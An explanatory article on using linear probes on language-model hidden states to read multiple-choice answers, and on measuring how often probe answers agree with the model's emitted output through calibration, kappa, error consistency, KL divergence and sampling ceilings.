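# Reading a language model's answer from a probe: when the internal readout matches the output and when it does not

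## What does it mean to read a model's answer with a probe?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a language model's internal activations. Researchers took up the method in the 2010s to find out what neural networks represent, and much of the early work concerned grammar, such as whether a word's part of speech could be predicted from a layer's activations. To read a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, researchers record the activations at the end of each prompt and train a classifier to map them to options. The option with the highest score is the *probe answer*. The *emitted answer* is the option in the model's actual output, given a stated method of generating and parsing the text. The two often match. When they differ, some researchers treat the probe answer as the better guide to the model's knowledge, but how far that is justified depends a good deal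 on how they built the probe.

### From question to text

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds something to the vector and keeps what was there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the step like this (leaving out some rescaling):

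h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention brings in information from earlier token positions. The MLP, a small network that processes each position separately, transforms the result. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a *hidden state*. It has around 4,000 entries in the models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that many probing papers use.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a fixed matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, called a *logit*. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and a decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to these probabilities. The model adds the chosen token to the input and repeats the process until the text is complete.

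A researcher can therefore read a model's answer at several points. They can parse the generated text, compare the logits of the tokens "A", "B" and "C" one step earlier, or go further back and apply a probe to a hidden state at some layer and position. If the model writes out its reasoning first, they can also take a reading at any token of that reasoning. Like a probe's output, logits come from multiplying a hidden state by a matrix of weights. The model's training sets the weights that produce the logits, whereas a researcher fits the probe's weights afterwards, to labels they choose.

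### Two designs

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the entries of a hidden state h, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple function. To choose among k options from a single state, the formula is

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W holds one row of weights per option and b one constant per option. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the k probabilities add up to one.

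Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, used this design. Their prompt contained the question, the options and the opening of a reply, such as "The correct answer is (". They took the hidden state at the last token of that opening, where the model would next produce an option's symbol, and fitted one classifier per layer. The classes are option positions, so the same weights for "A" have to work for every question, whatever option A happens to be. They therefore presented each question with its options in several orders, so that no position was correct more often than another. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) has an "answer probe" with the same formula, read at the last token of the query, but its classes are the entities that could be the answer. On a sorting task, where an answer is several tokens long, that probe predicts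 only the first token.

The other common design scores each candidate answer separately, so it doesn't need the fixed list of classes that the softmax design requires. It uses a single weight vector w to compute σ(w·h + b), where σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. The output is the probe's estimate of the probability that the candidate is correct. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies such a probe to multiple-choice prompts, at a token position belonging to each option. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, applied it to questions without options. They had the model produce one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled ones, added the reference answer if it was missing, fed each question-answer pair back through the model, and scored the resulting hidden state.

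In one of their examples, the question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same name. For the model Gemma 2 9B, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465, "Volvo" 0.080 and "BMW Group" 0.065, and gave three other wrong candidates less than 0.03 each. The design doesn't require the scores to add up to one, and these don't. "Volvo Buses" scored below one half, so on its own it would count as more likely wrong than right. It becomes the probe answer only because every other candidate scored lower.

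### Two training targets

The formula doesn't specify the labels, which matter more than the choice of design. Park and colleagues trained two probes on the same hidden states. The *knowledge probe* was trained to predict the benchmark's correct option, and the *prediction probe* to predict the option the model chose under greedy decoding.

A toy case shows how far the two can differ. Suppose a hidden state has just two entries, h = (2, 1), there are three options, and all the constants are zero. The knowledge probe has weights (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (−1, 1) for C. The score for A is 1×2 + 0×1 = 2, the score for B is 1, and the score for C is −2 + 1 = −1. Softmax gives A a probability of e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁻¹) = 7.39 / 10.47, or about 0.71. A prediction probe fitted to the same states might have ended up with different weights, and then its top option changes:

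| Option | Knowledge weights | Score | Probability | Prediction weights | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.71 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.26 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.26 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.71 |
| C | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.04 | (0, −1) | −1 | 0.04 |

Both probes read the state correctly, but the knowledge probe outputs A and the prediction probe outputs B, with equal confidence, because they measure different things.

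"The probe's answer" has two meanings. A prediction probe forecasts the model's output, so if it forecasts B and the model then emits A, the probe is wrong. A knowledge probe gives the best estimate of the correct answer that a weighted sum of the model's internal state can provide, using weights fitted to an answer key. If that estimate is A and the model emits B, either may be right. Park and colleagues found that prediction probes were more accurate at forecasting the output, often above 90%, than knowledge probes were at identifying the correct answer, so in the models they studied, the upcoming output was easier to read from the internal state than the correct answer.

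Some papers use another target that is easy to confuse with these. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on the hidden state after the question to predict whether the model's answer would be correct. Such a probe gives only a confidence score. A low score suggests that the model will answer incorrectly, but it doesn't identify the right answer, so there is no probe answer to compare with the model's output.

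### Ranking and calibration

A probe that outputs numbers can be good in two separate ways, one of which is ranking positive cases above negative ones. The usual measure of ranking is *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (often written AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly drawn positive case scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

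The Volvo question, for example, had two correct candidates and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The probe scored the right answer higher in all eight, a value of 1. The model's own probability of generating each candidate was higher for the right answer in three of the eight, or 0.375, because "Volvo" ranked below "BMW" and "Volvo Buses" ranked below all four wrong candidates.

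Gekhman and colleagues count pairs within one question. Many papers instead pool all questions first, which can make a probe look better than it is. Suppose a probe can only separate easy questions from hard ones. If the labels record whether the model answered correctly, the probe's pooled AUC will be well above 0.5, even though it can't choose between two answers to the same question. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which studies language models that generate text by diffusion, avoids this problem by comparing passing and failing attempts only within the same problem. The within-question figure is the relevant one for a probe meant to pick an option.

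The other quality is *calibration*. If a probe is well calibrated, about 70% of the cases to which it assigns 0.7 turn out positive. Expected calibration error (ECE) is computed by grouping predictions with similar probabilities into bins. It is the average gap between each bin's mean predicted probability and its actual share of positives, weighted by bin size. By convention, an ECE below 0.05 is good.

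A probe can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) gave medical questions with proposed answers to four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, asked whether each answer was correct, and applied probes at the last token of the prompt. The probes had a mean AUC of 0.775 but a mean ECE of 0.341, so their probabilities were off by about 34 percentage points on average. Platt scaling, which passes the scores through a fitted logistic curve, cut the ECE to 0.135. It does not change the AUC, because an increasing curve keeps the scores in the same order.

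A probe can also be well calibrated but uninformative. If it gives every case the same probability, equal to the overall share of positives, its ECE is near zero, but it does not distinguish one case from another. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) therefore prefers the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), which penalises uninformative forecasts as well as overconfident ones. Probes are not inherently badly calibrated. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.81 and an ECE of 0.014 for a probe on a 4-billion-parameter model.

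Calibration hardly matters for picking the top option, since only the order of the scores counts. It matters when someone acts on the number, for example by accepting the probe's answer when its score is above 0.9 and letting the model write its own answer otherwise. The 0.71 in the toy example is a real probability only if somebody has checked the probe's scores against outcomes.

### Why not just let the model answer?

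One attraction of probes is that they need little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as a prompted language model doing the same job, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation, because the monitored model computes its activations anyway and the probe adds only a few multiplications. That saving is relative to running a second model over the same request, so it does not carry over directly to reading answers. If the answer is a single token, the model produces the logits almost immediately after the last hidden state, so a probe saves almost nothing. The pairwise design can take far more computation than generating an answer, because every candidate needs its own run through the model.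 Gekhman and colleagues name the amount of computation as a main limitation of their approach.

Reading a probe saves computation when the alternative is generating a long solution. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used the hidden state before generation began to predict which of several models would solve a problem, then sent the problem to a suitable one. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this matched the best single model at up to 70% lower inference cost. But the probes got worse at higher reasoning effort, where skipping the text would save the most. Raising the reasoning effort of the model GPT-OSS-20B from low to high increased its accuracy on mathematics from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the linear probe's AUC from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so at least some of the information seems to have been present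 in a form that a linear probe could not read.

A probe on the prompt also gives its result before the model writes any text, early enough to stop a bad answer from reaching anyone. Mishra and colleagues have medicine in mind, where a fluent reply with a wrong dosage could do serious harm.

People also use probes when they distrust the output. A model may favour a certain option letter, repeat a popular misconception, or follow an instruction to answer falsely, and a probe that reads from earlier in the model's computation might avoid the distortion. This use demands the most of a probe. The probe has to report something about the model that the output doesn't show, so predicting the output isn't enough, and we need some assurance that the information comes from the model.

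### What the probe itself may have learned

A probe is itself a trained model. Suppose a hidden state records that a prompt contains the numbers 17 and 25, and a probe outputs 42. The model may have added the numbers, or the probe may have learned to add. The second explanation is more plausible when the probe is more flexible, which is the main reason researchers prefer linear probes. High accuracy shows that the information is *decodable*, meaning that a probe of this kind can recover it from the state, but doesn't show whether the model uses it.

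Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure the problem. They trained probes on ELMo, an earlier language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They also built a *control task*, in which they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept wherever it occurred. Since the tags meant nothing, a probe could do well only by memorising which word had which tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it could learn arbitrary labels almost as well as true ones. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised the latter's selectivity to 16.6 points and barely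 reduced its accuracy on the real task.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that in a control task "love" must always have the same tag, whereas in English it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it an odd comparison for a task where context matters. The worry that probes memorise has held up better than control tasks themselves. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which trained 1,272 nonlinear probes on language models, reports a memorisation share of 0.72, meaning that in most cases where a probe had learned something from its training examples, almost none of it carried over to new ones.

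Even a linear probe can usually fit any labels, including random ones, when a hidden state has 4,000 entries and there are only 1,000 training examples. Accuracy on the training examples is then worthless as evidence, so the probe has to be tested on *held-out data*, examples that were not used to train it. The held-out examples also must not be close variants of the training examples. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reads many similar states from each piece of written reasoning, so it puts all states from one question in either the training data or the held-out data. Mishra and colleagues likewise kept the right and wrong answers to each question together. They also trained a probe on shuffled labels, the nearest equivalent of a control task for this kind of data, and its AUC was 0.488, about chance.

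Shuffling catches memorisation and leaks between the training and test data, but not shortcuts. If correct answers in a dataset tend to be longer, a probe can learn to detect length, and since shuffling destroys that pattern too, the control won't reveal the problem. A simple classifier trained on the visible text alone can test for such shortcuts, and it often performs quite well. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* reports an AUC of 0.78 for a text-only baseline and 0.81 for the probe. In one comparison by Lugoloobi and colleagues, using the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics, question length alone scored 0.73 and the linear probe 0.68, although the probe won in most other settings. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten surface features of the answer text matched or beat probes when both were applied to new data.

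Testing a probe on a new dataset is harsher than testing it on held-out examples from the dataset it was trained on. When Mishra and colleagues trained probes on American exam questions and tested them on Indian ones, the AUC fell by 0.21, to between 0.52 and 0.60. Rewriting the Indian questions in the American style made no difference. By elimination, they suspect the drop comes from how each exam's writers construct the wrong options. Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of attack requests in short prompts and 99% in very long ones.

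Choosing the layer and position can cause a subtler kind of overfitting. A model has dozens of layers and a prompt has many tokens, and each combination gives a different probe. If a researcher tries them all and reports the best, part of its advantage over the others is luck. Gekhman and colleagues chose the layer on a separate development set, and Park and colleagues on validation data. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* acknowledges that it takes the maximum over layers on the same scores it reports, so its figures are probably somewhat too high.

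There is no settled rule for which token position to probe. Lugoloobi and colleagues searched the last few tokens of the prompt, which are fixed and mark the start of the model's turn. EleutherAI, an open research group, compared probing the last token with probing the average over all tokens on two collections of text classification datasets. Averaging worked better on one collection and the last token on the other. A weak result from one layer and one token may therefore mean only that the information is at another layer or token.

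## How is a probe's answer compared with the model's output?

To compare a probe with a model, a researcher needs one answer from each for every question. The probe's answer is its highest-scoring option, but the model's answer depends on how the researcher obtains it. Suppose a chat model would reply "Sure! The correct answer is C" to a four-option question. Its most probable first token is "Sure", which isn't an option. If the researcher compares only the logits of the four option letters at that position, "A" might have the highest. The full text gives C, and if the researcher samples the text instead of decoding it greedily, another run might end in B. Of these outputs, a probe that scores A highest matches only the one taken from the letter logits.

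A study that reports how often a probe agrees with the model's output should also state whether the output was greedy or sampled, whether it took the answer from the first token or the full text, whether the model chose from fixed options or answered freely, and how it handled replies that contained no answer.

### First tokens and written answers

The quickest way to get an answer from a model is to run the prompt once, compare the probabilities of the option letters as the next token, and take the largest. This is a forced choice, since the method returns a letter whatever the model was about to write. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) distinguishes two measures of confidence in that letter:

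p_raw = P(ℓ*), and p_norm = P(ℓ*) / Σ P(ℓ)

Here ℓ* is the predicted letter, and the sum runs over the option letters. If "C" has a probability of 0.03 and the other three letters have a combined probability of 0.01, the raw confidence is 0.03 and the normalised confidence is 0.75. The normalised figure looks like a fairly confident choice of C, although the model would almost certainly start its reply with something other than a letter. If the model reasons before it answers, neither figure gives the probability of its final answer.

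Two papers from 2024 measured how often the first-token choice differs from the written answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six chat models of the time questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 414 questions from opinion surveys. They decoded the replies greedily. To find the chosen option in each reply to the survey questions, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier. It was right on 99% of hand-labelled test replies, against 55% for simple string matching. On MMLU, with an instruction to give only a single letter, the results were:

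| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy of text | Accuracy of first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

A probe and a model's output can have similar accuracy and still give different answers to many questions, so comparing accuracy alone can miss how often they disagree. For Mistral 7B v0.1, the two accuracies are nearly the same, but the answers differ on about one question in seven. For Llama 2 7B, the accuracies are only six points apart, but the answers differ on half the questions.

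The first-token answer differed from the written answer on 66.2% of the survey questions for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for the 70B version. Refusals explained part of this mismatch, but a considerable share remained after excluding them. When the prompt included a sample question with the reply "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, while the written answers were spread more evenly.

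*Look at the Text*, a follow-up by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), found a 56.8% mismatch between first-token and written answers for Gemma 7B on MMLU, where the written answers were 50.8% accurate and the first-token answers 30.2%. The mismatch arose partly because the models often didn't start their replies with the answer. Llama 2 always began with a space token, and Gemma usually began with the word "Answer:". Reading a later token helped slightly, but the written answers remained more robust. When the researchers shuffled the options, written answers changed less than first-token answers for Gemma and both Llama models, and about equally for Mistral, whose mismatch was only 10.2%.

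These models are old and small by current standards, but newer models have the same problem. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, measured how often the most probable first token was a valid option. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was valid on 9.5% of MMLU questions and 2.4% of questions from SciQ, a set of science questions. Restricting the choice to the option letters still gave 63.1% accuracy on MMLU and 97.1% on SciQ. The ranking of the letters was therefore informative even though the most probable first token was rarely one of them.

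Their remedy was *prefilling*, which means writing the start of the model's reply for it, in this case "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". The share of valid first tokens for Llama 3.1 8B rose to 99.3% on MMLU and 100% on SciQ, but Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, reached only 41.2% on MMLU. Park and colleagues also used prefilling, ending their prompts with "The correct answer is (". Prefilling makes the comparison cleaner because the probe and the model's choice are read at the same position. But it also prevents the model from refusing, adding a preamble or reasoning first, and it can change the answer. With prefilling, the first-token accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU rose from 63.1% to 68.4%. A probe can therefore agree closely with prefilled answers without matching the answers a user would see.

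Even when the first token of a reply is a valid answer letter, it may not be the model's choice. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article and the choice is C.

The largest comparison of ways to obtain an answer comes from survey research. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on ten open models, using 32 million simulated survey responses. Some methods read token probabilities, some restrict the model to a valid option in a fixed format, and some let it write freely and then have the same model classify its own text. The paper also measures how consistent the choices are when the format and order of the options change, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, first-token probabilities scored 0.27, restricted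 choice 0.74 and classified free text 0.76. Token-probability methods also gave more invalid responses, particularly with reasoning models, even though the probabilities were read only after the reasoning had ended. The study aimed to predict people's votes and opinions, so its accuracy results don't carry over to probing. Its consistency results are more relevant, because if a model's first-token choice changes with the order of the options, a probe trained to predict that choice has to learn the effect of the order too.

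### Replies without an answer

Free-form text needs a *parser*, a program that extracts the chosen option. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses three. The strict parser accepts only the exact format requested, such as "Answer: A". The robust parser allows small variations in the wording around the letter, and the third takes the label saved when the model generated the text. The main results use the robust parser because the strict one can reject clear replies.

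How often parsing fails depends on both the model and the questions. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that parsing failed on 5.2% of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's answers to easy science questions and 47.4% of its answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the failure rate stayed below 4% on all six benchmarks.

Researchers deal with unparseable replies in different ways. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes them. Its parser failed on 1.3% of 500 manually checked replies, mostly because the model gave contradictory answers or buried the answer in thousands of tokens. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) dropped an average of 17% of responses because it couldn't extract an answer or a statement of confidence. *ABCD* (2026) substitutes a random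 option when the model gives no answer.

How a researcher handles replies with no parseable answer can change the agreement figure by several percentage points. Suppose a model gives 90 parseable replies to 100 four-option questions, and the probe matches 72 of them. Agreement is 80% if the researcher drops the other ten questions, 72% if they count them as mismatches, and 74.5% on average if they fill in the missing answers with random options. Models probably give rambling or contradictory replies more often on hard questions, in which case the 80% describes an easier set of questions than the original 100.

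Refusals are a separate problem, because a probe with four classes always returns one of the four and can't match a refusal. In the 2024 studies, Llama 2 7B refused all 895 "moral scenarios" questions in MMLU, but the first-token method still assigned it an answer to each. Wang and colleagues gave their classifier extra labels for refusals, for "I don't know" and for replies that no option is correct. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, abstaining is one of the valid answers. I think a probe study would be most informative if it reported the share of questions the model answered, and agreement on those questions alone.

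A parser can also return the wrong answer without failing. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) recorded the last number in each reply as the model's rating. Grok 4.3 sometimes gave its rating before explaining it, and in 25 of 2,400 trials the parser recorded a number from the explanation instead. In 14 of those trials the number was within the permitted range, so a check for impossible values would have missed it. The researchers found the errors because they had kept the raw text.

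### Measuring agreement

Once every question i has a probe answer a_i and an emitted answer m_i, the simplest measure is the share of the N questions on which they match:

agreement = (number of questions with a_i = m_i) / N

The main weakness of this comparison is that two readouts can match for uninteresting reasons, such as a shared preference for certain letters. With one prompt, the first-token method picked C about 85% of the time. A "probe" that always outputs C, without using any information from the model, would match that readout on about 85% of the questions.

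*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e that two independent readouts would reach if each kept its own letter frequencies:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_e = Σ P(y)Q(y)

P(y) and Q(y) are the shares of questions on which the model and the probe choose letter y. For the constant probe, p_o and p_e are both 0.85, so κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that κ equals p if one classifier copies the other's answer with probability p and otherwise draws an answer independently from the same letter frequencies. If the letter frequencies differ, κ equals p times an extra factor, which is 1 when the classifier being copied uses all letters equally often.

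A second uninteresting reason for agreement is that both readouts are often right. Kappa doesn't remove it, because the correct answers to a well-shuffled test are spread evenly over the letters. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore base the expected agreement on accuracy. For two readouts with accuracies s and t on questions with k options, it is

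expected agreement = st + (1 − s)(1 − t) / (k − 1)

The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option, assuming that errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. The full measure uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options, and it reduces to this formula when each model puts all its probability on one option.

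### A worked example with 100 questions

Suppose a model and a knowledge probe answer 100 four-option questions, with these results:

| | Probe right | Probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 55 | 5 |
| Model wrong | 15 | 25 (same wrong option on 12) |

The model is 60% accurate and the probe 70%. They give the same answer on 55 + 12 = 67 questions. From the accuracies alone, the expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.46, or 46%. If the model and the probe each use the four letters equally often, the expected agreement in Cohen's kappa is 25%.

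| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | (55 + 12) / 100 | 67% |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.67 − 0.25) / 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Agreement corrected for accuracy | (0.67 − 0.46) / 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Error consistency | (0.80 − 0.54) / 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Model's errors reproduced | 12 / 40 | 30% |

In the last row, where the model is wrong, the probe gives the same wrong answer in only 12 of 40 cases. It gives the right answer in 15 and a different wrong answer in 13. The probe therefore predicts the model's output well when the model is right (55 of 60 cases) but poorly when the model is wrong.

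The 67% agreement doesn't show this because most of it comes from questions that the probe and the model both got right. An answer key, which contains no information about the model, would agree with the model on 60 questions and reproduce none of its errors. So if this knowledge probe improved until it was always right, its agreement with the model would fall from 67% to 60%. With a model that is 95% accurate, the answer key would reach 95% agreement, and raw agreement would be almost useless for telling whether a probe tracks the model or the truth.

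Kappa also doesn't show whether the probe matches the model's wrong answers as often as its right ones. A kappa of 0.56 can be read as describing a probe that copies the model's answer 56% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four letters at random. Such a probe would reach the same 67% agreement as the actual probe (0.56 + 0.44 × 0.25 = 0.67), but it would copy wrong answers as often as right ones. It would therefore reproduce about 27 of the model's 40 errors, compared with 12 for the actual probe.

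*Error consistency*, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced for comparing image classifiers with people, applies kappa to whether each answer is correct. In the example, the two readouts are both right or both wrong on 80 questions, where chance would give 54. This is a good measure of whether they tend to fail on the same questions, but it counts the 13 questions where they give different wrong answers as agreement, so it isn't suitable for deciding whether a probe predicts the emitted option. Klein and colleagues also show that if exactly one of two classifiers is always right, error consistency is zero however accurate the other is, and that large differences in accuracy rule out high values.

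Agreement on the model's errors needs its own chance level. If the errors were independent, the probe would be wrong on 30% of the model's 40 errors and pick the same wrong option a third of the time, which makes four matches. The twelve matches in this example are clearly more than that, so there is some link between the probe's errors and the model's. The link could come from the questions, because some wrong options may be easy to mistake for the right one. A mistake in the answer key also looks like a shared error when both readouts were right. Accurate models also make few errors, which leaves little data. With 40 errors, a rough 95% interval around 30% runs from 16% to 44%, compared with 58% to 76% for the overall agreement of 67%. Error consistency is noisy too. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true value of 0.5, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials.

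### Comparing whole distributions

The measures so far use only the top option. If the probe and the model both give probabilities, a researcher can compare the full distributions with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y))

The KL divergence, KL(P‖Q), compares the model's distribution over the options, P, with the probe's, Q. It is zero if the two are identical and grows as Q gives too little probability to options that are likely under P. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

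Goel and colleagues use two pairs of distributions to show what measures that compare only the top option leave out. The pair (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) disagree on the top option, but their KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats. The pair (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) agree on the top option but have a KL divergence of 0.62 nats. Swapping the two distributions in the second pair raises the divergence to 1.57 nats.

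A low KL doesn't guarantee that the probe and the model have the same top option, and a high KL may only mean that the probe is badly calibrated. KL also doesn't correct for accuracy, and it becomes infinite if the probe gives zero probability to an option the model might choose. The normalisation problem affects KL too, since the model's distribution over four letters may describe only 4% of its next-token probability. For free-form answers, the researcher has to sample many replies and estimate the model's distribution, P, from how often each option occurs.

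### The ceiling set by sampling

When the model's answers are sampled, even a perfect probe can't match all of them. Suppose that on some question the model picks its options with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The best possible prediction is always the first option, and it's right 70% of the time. Two samples from the model agree with each other less often than that:

0.7² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.52

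If a model gives its most common answer to a question 70% of the time, 70% is the highest agreement a probe that always gives one answer can reach. The same figure would be mediocre for a model that always gives the same answer. The probe also matches the model's samples more often than the samples match each other, which shows only that it has learned the most common answer. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), which compares probability-based and text-based tests of whether language models misgender people, derives the same kind of limit, in which the smallest possible chance of disagreement depends on how probable the most likely next token is.

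For a whole dataset, the ceiling is the probability of the model's most common answer, averaged over questions. If half the questions have the distribution above and the model always gives the same answer to each of the rest, the ceiling is 85%. Researchers usually don't know these probabilities, but they can roughly bound the ceiling by sampling two answers per question. The ceiling lies between the rate at which the two samples agree and the square root of that rate. If they agree on 52% of questions, the ceiling is between 52% and 72%.

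Greedy decoding removes this ceiling because the model then gives one fixed answer to each prompt, apart from small numerical differences between runs. This makes agreement easier to interpret, but it also changes which answer the probe is compared with. In a free-form reply, the answer at the end of the greedy text may not be the one the model gives most often when sampled. Someone who wants to predict what users will see from a sampled model should compare the probe with samples and report the ceiling too.

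### Is the error in the probe or in the model?

When a probe gives a wrong answer, it may have correctly read a wrong value from the hidden state, or the state may contain nothing usable and the probe's answer may be arbitrary. Neither accuracy nor the probe's confidence distinguishes the two cases, but a *split-half test* can help. The researcher trains two new probes on disjoint halves of the training data and compares their answers on the examples the original probe got wrong. If the state contains a definite wrong value, both new probes should find it and give the same wrong answer. If the state contains nothing usable, their answers depend on accidents of their training data and will often differ.

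In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, processed about 4,000 simulated sessions on a website with a login page. Three failed logins locked the account permanently, and logging out reset the count. The third failure produced the same error message as the first two, so only counting the failures could reveal that the account was locked. A linear probe predicted which of six states the session was in, such as "logged in", "two failures" or "locked". It was right 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a classifier given only the text of the transcript.

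The probe did much worse at telling "two failures" from "locked". When the order of events was essential, it was right 50.8% of the time, about chance for two states. Yet it was 79% to 93% confident in its wrong answers, which might have led someone to conclude that the model firmly believed the wrong thing about the account.

The two half-trained probes agreed on only 34% of the original probe's errors. Even for the pair of states confused most consistently, they agreed on only 62%. This suggests that the errors came from the probe, and that the model apparently held no usable count rather than a wrong one. But the errors weren't entirely random. As more uneventful turns followed the last failed login, the probe increasingly misclassified "two failures" as "locked", and its accuracy on that state fell from 82% to 10%. Something that changes with the length of the wait seems to have biased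 its guesses toward "locked".

The same test works when a knowledge probe disagrees with the model's output. If two probes, each trained on half the data, both predict B where the model outputs A, the hidden state probably carries a stable signal for B. If they predict B and D, there isn't much of a disagreement with the model to explain. Low agreement between the probes is somewhat ambiguous because each has less training data and is noisier than the original, so it's sensible to check how often they agree on examples the original probe got right. High agreement can also mislead, because both probes can learn the same shortcut, such as option length, and make the same mistakes.

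### Does the probe add anything to the output?

A probe might also be useful when combined with the output. To test this, researchers often train one predictor on features of the output, such as the model's confidence in its answer, and a second on those features plus some internal ones. If the second predictor has a lower error on held-out data, and the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero, this suggests that the internal features contain information the output lacks.

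Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, tested this reasoning in a setting where they knew the right conclusion. They used vision transformers, which classify images, so their numbers don't transfer directly to language models. The internal features were *routing* signals, which describe how a network directs an input through its parts. For each of six models, they used half of the images to fit a logistic curve that predicts from the model's confidence whether its classification is correct. For the other half, they kept the real confidence values and routing signals but replaced the real record of right and wrong classifications with one drawn at random from that curve. Because the new labels depended on confidence alone, routing could add no information about them. This makes the test an *exact null*, in which any reported gain in information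 is a false positive.

A test counted as showing a gain only if the 95% intervals for the improvement in two measures of error, log loss and the Brier score, both lay above zero. Routing still showed a gain in 308 of 600 tests when the probe was a small neural network, but in none when the probe was linear.

The intervals were misleading because they left out variation in how well the probes' training went. The researchers computed them by bootstrapping, which means resampling the test examples many times and recalculating the difference between the same two trained probes each time. Such an interval shows whether one trained probe predicts better than the other on this sort of data, and often one did. But a probe can be better because its training happened to go better, and resampling the test set can't reveal that.

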